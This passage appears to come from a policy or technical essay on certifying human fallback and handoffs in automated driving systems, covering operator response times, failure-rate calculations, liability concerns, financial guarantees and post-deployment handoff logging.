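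They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. This seems too lenient for a time-critical handoff. A checklist can establish that the alert is audible and the controls work, but the safety argument depends on how many people respond in time, and that has to be measured. For slower decisions, such as reviewing a maintenance estimate the next morning, a checklist and a small study may be enough.

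Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, companies could describe almost any arrangement as compliant after the fact. The applicant should therefore choose the deadline, the definition of a late response and the acceptable rate of such responses before testing begins.

### Whether the human is there to take the blame

Critics object that a human fallback may shift blame more than it prevents harm. If an alert sounds two seconds before a collision, the operator is formally in control at the moment of impact but had no chance to avoid it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the ability to do so, and create an illusion of human control.

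The objection is strongest when the human makes the system less safe. Suppose, as in the illustrative example, that 91.7% of operators respond in time and the automatic fallback handles the rest. The fallback fails once in 1,000 attempts. If operators who take over make a serious mistake once in 100, the overall failure rate per handoff is:

0.917 × 0.01 + 0.083 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0093

Using the fallback every time would give a failure rate of 0.001, so including the human operator makes failure about nine times as likely. If operators make a serious mistake only once in 10,000 times, the combined rate is about 0.00017, and including them makes failure about one-sixth as likely. An applicant that hasn't measured how often operators make mistakes can't know whether including them makes failure more or less likely.

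The calculation also assumes that the fallback's chance of failure doesn't depend on why the handoff happened. But heavy snow could both obscure the view of the network's camera and lengthen the fallback's stopping distance. Engineers should therefore test the fallback in the conditions that cause handoffs.

The law can protect people from blame when they had no chance to act. The FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving. It also warns against underestimating the demands on people who supervise these systems. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act protects the person in charge from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, including during the transition period.

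Bauer argues that oversight is hard to certify because clients can't see it in the system's output, and people lose the ability to take over when the system rarely fails. He considers a financial remedy, in which a provider makes its promise of a capable human fallback more credible by agreeing to pay if the fallback fails. If a failure would cost the client €1 million and the client could prove it only half the time, the provider would have to promise €2 million for the client to recover the full loss on average.

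Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that large because it looks like a penalty, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human fallback as a reason to enforce one. His work concerns expert services rather than vehicles and uses calibrated rather than measured values, and he heads a compliance firm. The idea is still useful because it would give the provider a financial reason to test whether its operators can take over.

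Human fallback may still be useful despite this objection, but the burden is on the applicant to show that people have enough time, information and control, and that they reduce harm compared with the automatic fallback alone. If an applicant can't show this, it would be more honest to certify the system without a human fallback, or to restrict it to conditions where it doesn't need one.

### What a certifier could accept

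The handoff logic is the easiest part to certify. Unlike the network, it is a small conventional program with written requirements, and authorities have accepted proofs about that kind of software before. The applicant could submit the timed model, the properties, the model checker's results and tests showing that the installed program follows the model. The applicant would also need to connect each alert to a specific assumption in the proof about the network. Without that connection, the handoff logic could be correct but never receive the signal to start.

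Human performance needs a different kind of evidence. The certifier should see the full distribution of response times, including the slowest, and how often people who responded in time took the wrong action. Test participants should resemble the actual operators in age, training and fatigue, and at least some should not know when the handoff will come. The applicant must also report the monitor's false alarms and misses under operating conditions, since operators who have heard many false alarms may respond more slowly than participants who have heard none.

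Handoff logs show whether the experimental results hold in service. Each entry should record which assumption failed, when the alert began, when the operator responded, what they did, who had control at each moment and whether the fallback was needed. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, the new UN rules for cars include monitoring after deployment, so manufacturers may have to collect some of this information anyway.

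Suppose an authority accepts a system on the evidence that 8.3% of responses are late, with a fallback that handles those cases safely. If the first 1,000 logged handoffs include 120 late responses instead of the expected 83, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The manufacturer might have to give earlier warnings or restrict the operating conditions until it finds the cause. The certificate could state this rule and the number of late responses that triggers it.

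Logs will be less useful for rare failures. A fleet with ten handoffs a month needs more than eight years to record 1,000, but the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. The applicant should therefore agree to keep handoff records for as long as the authority needs them to check the original claim.
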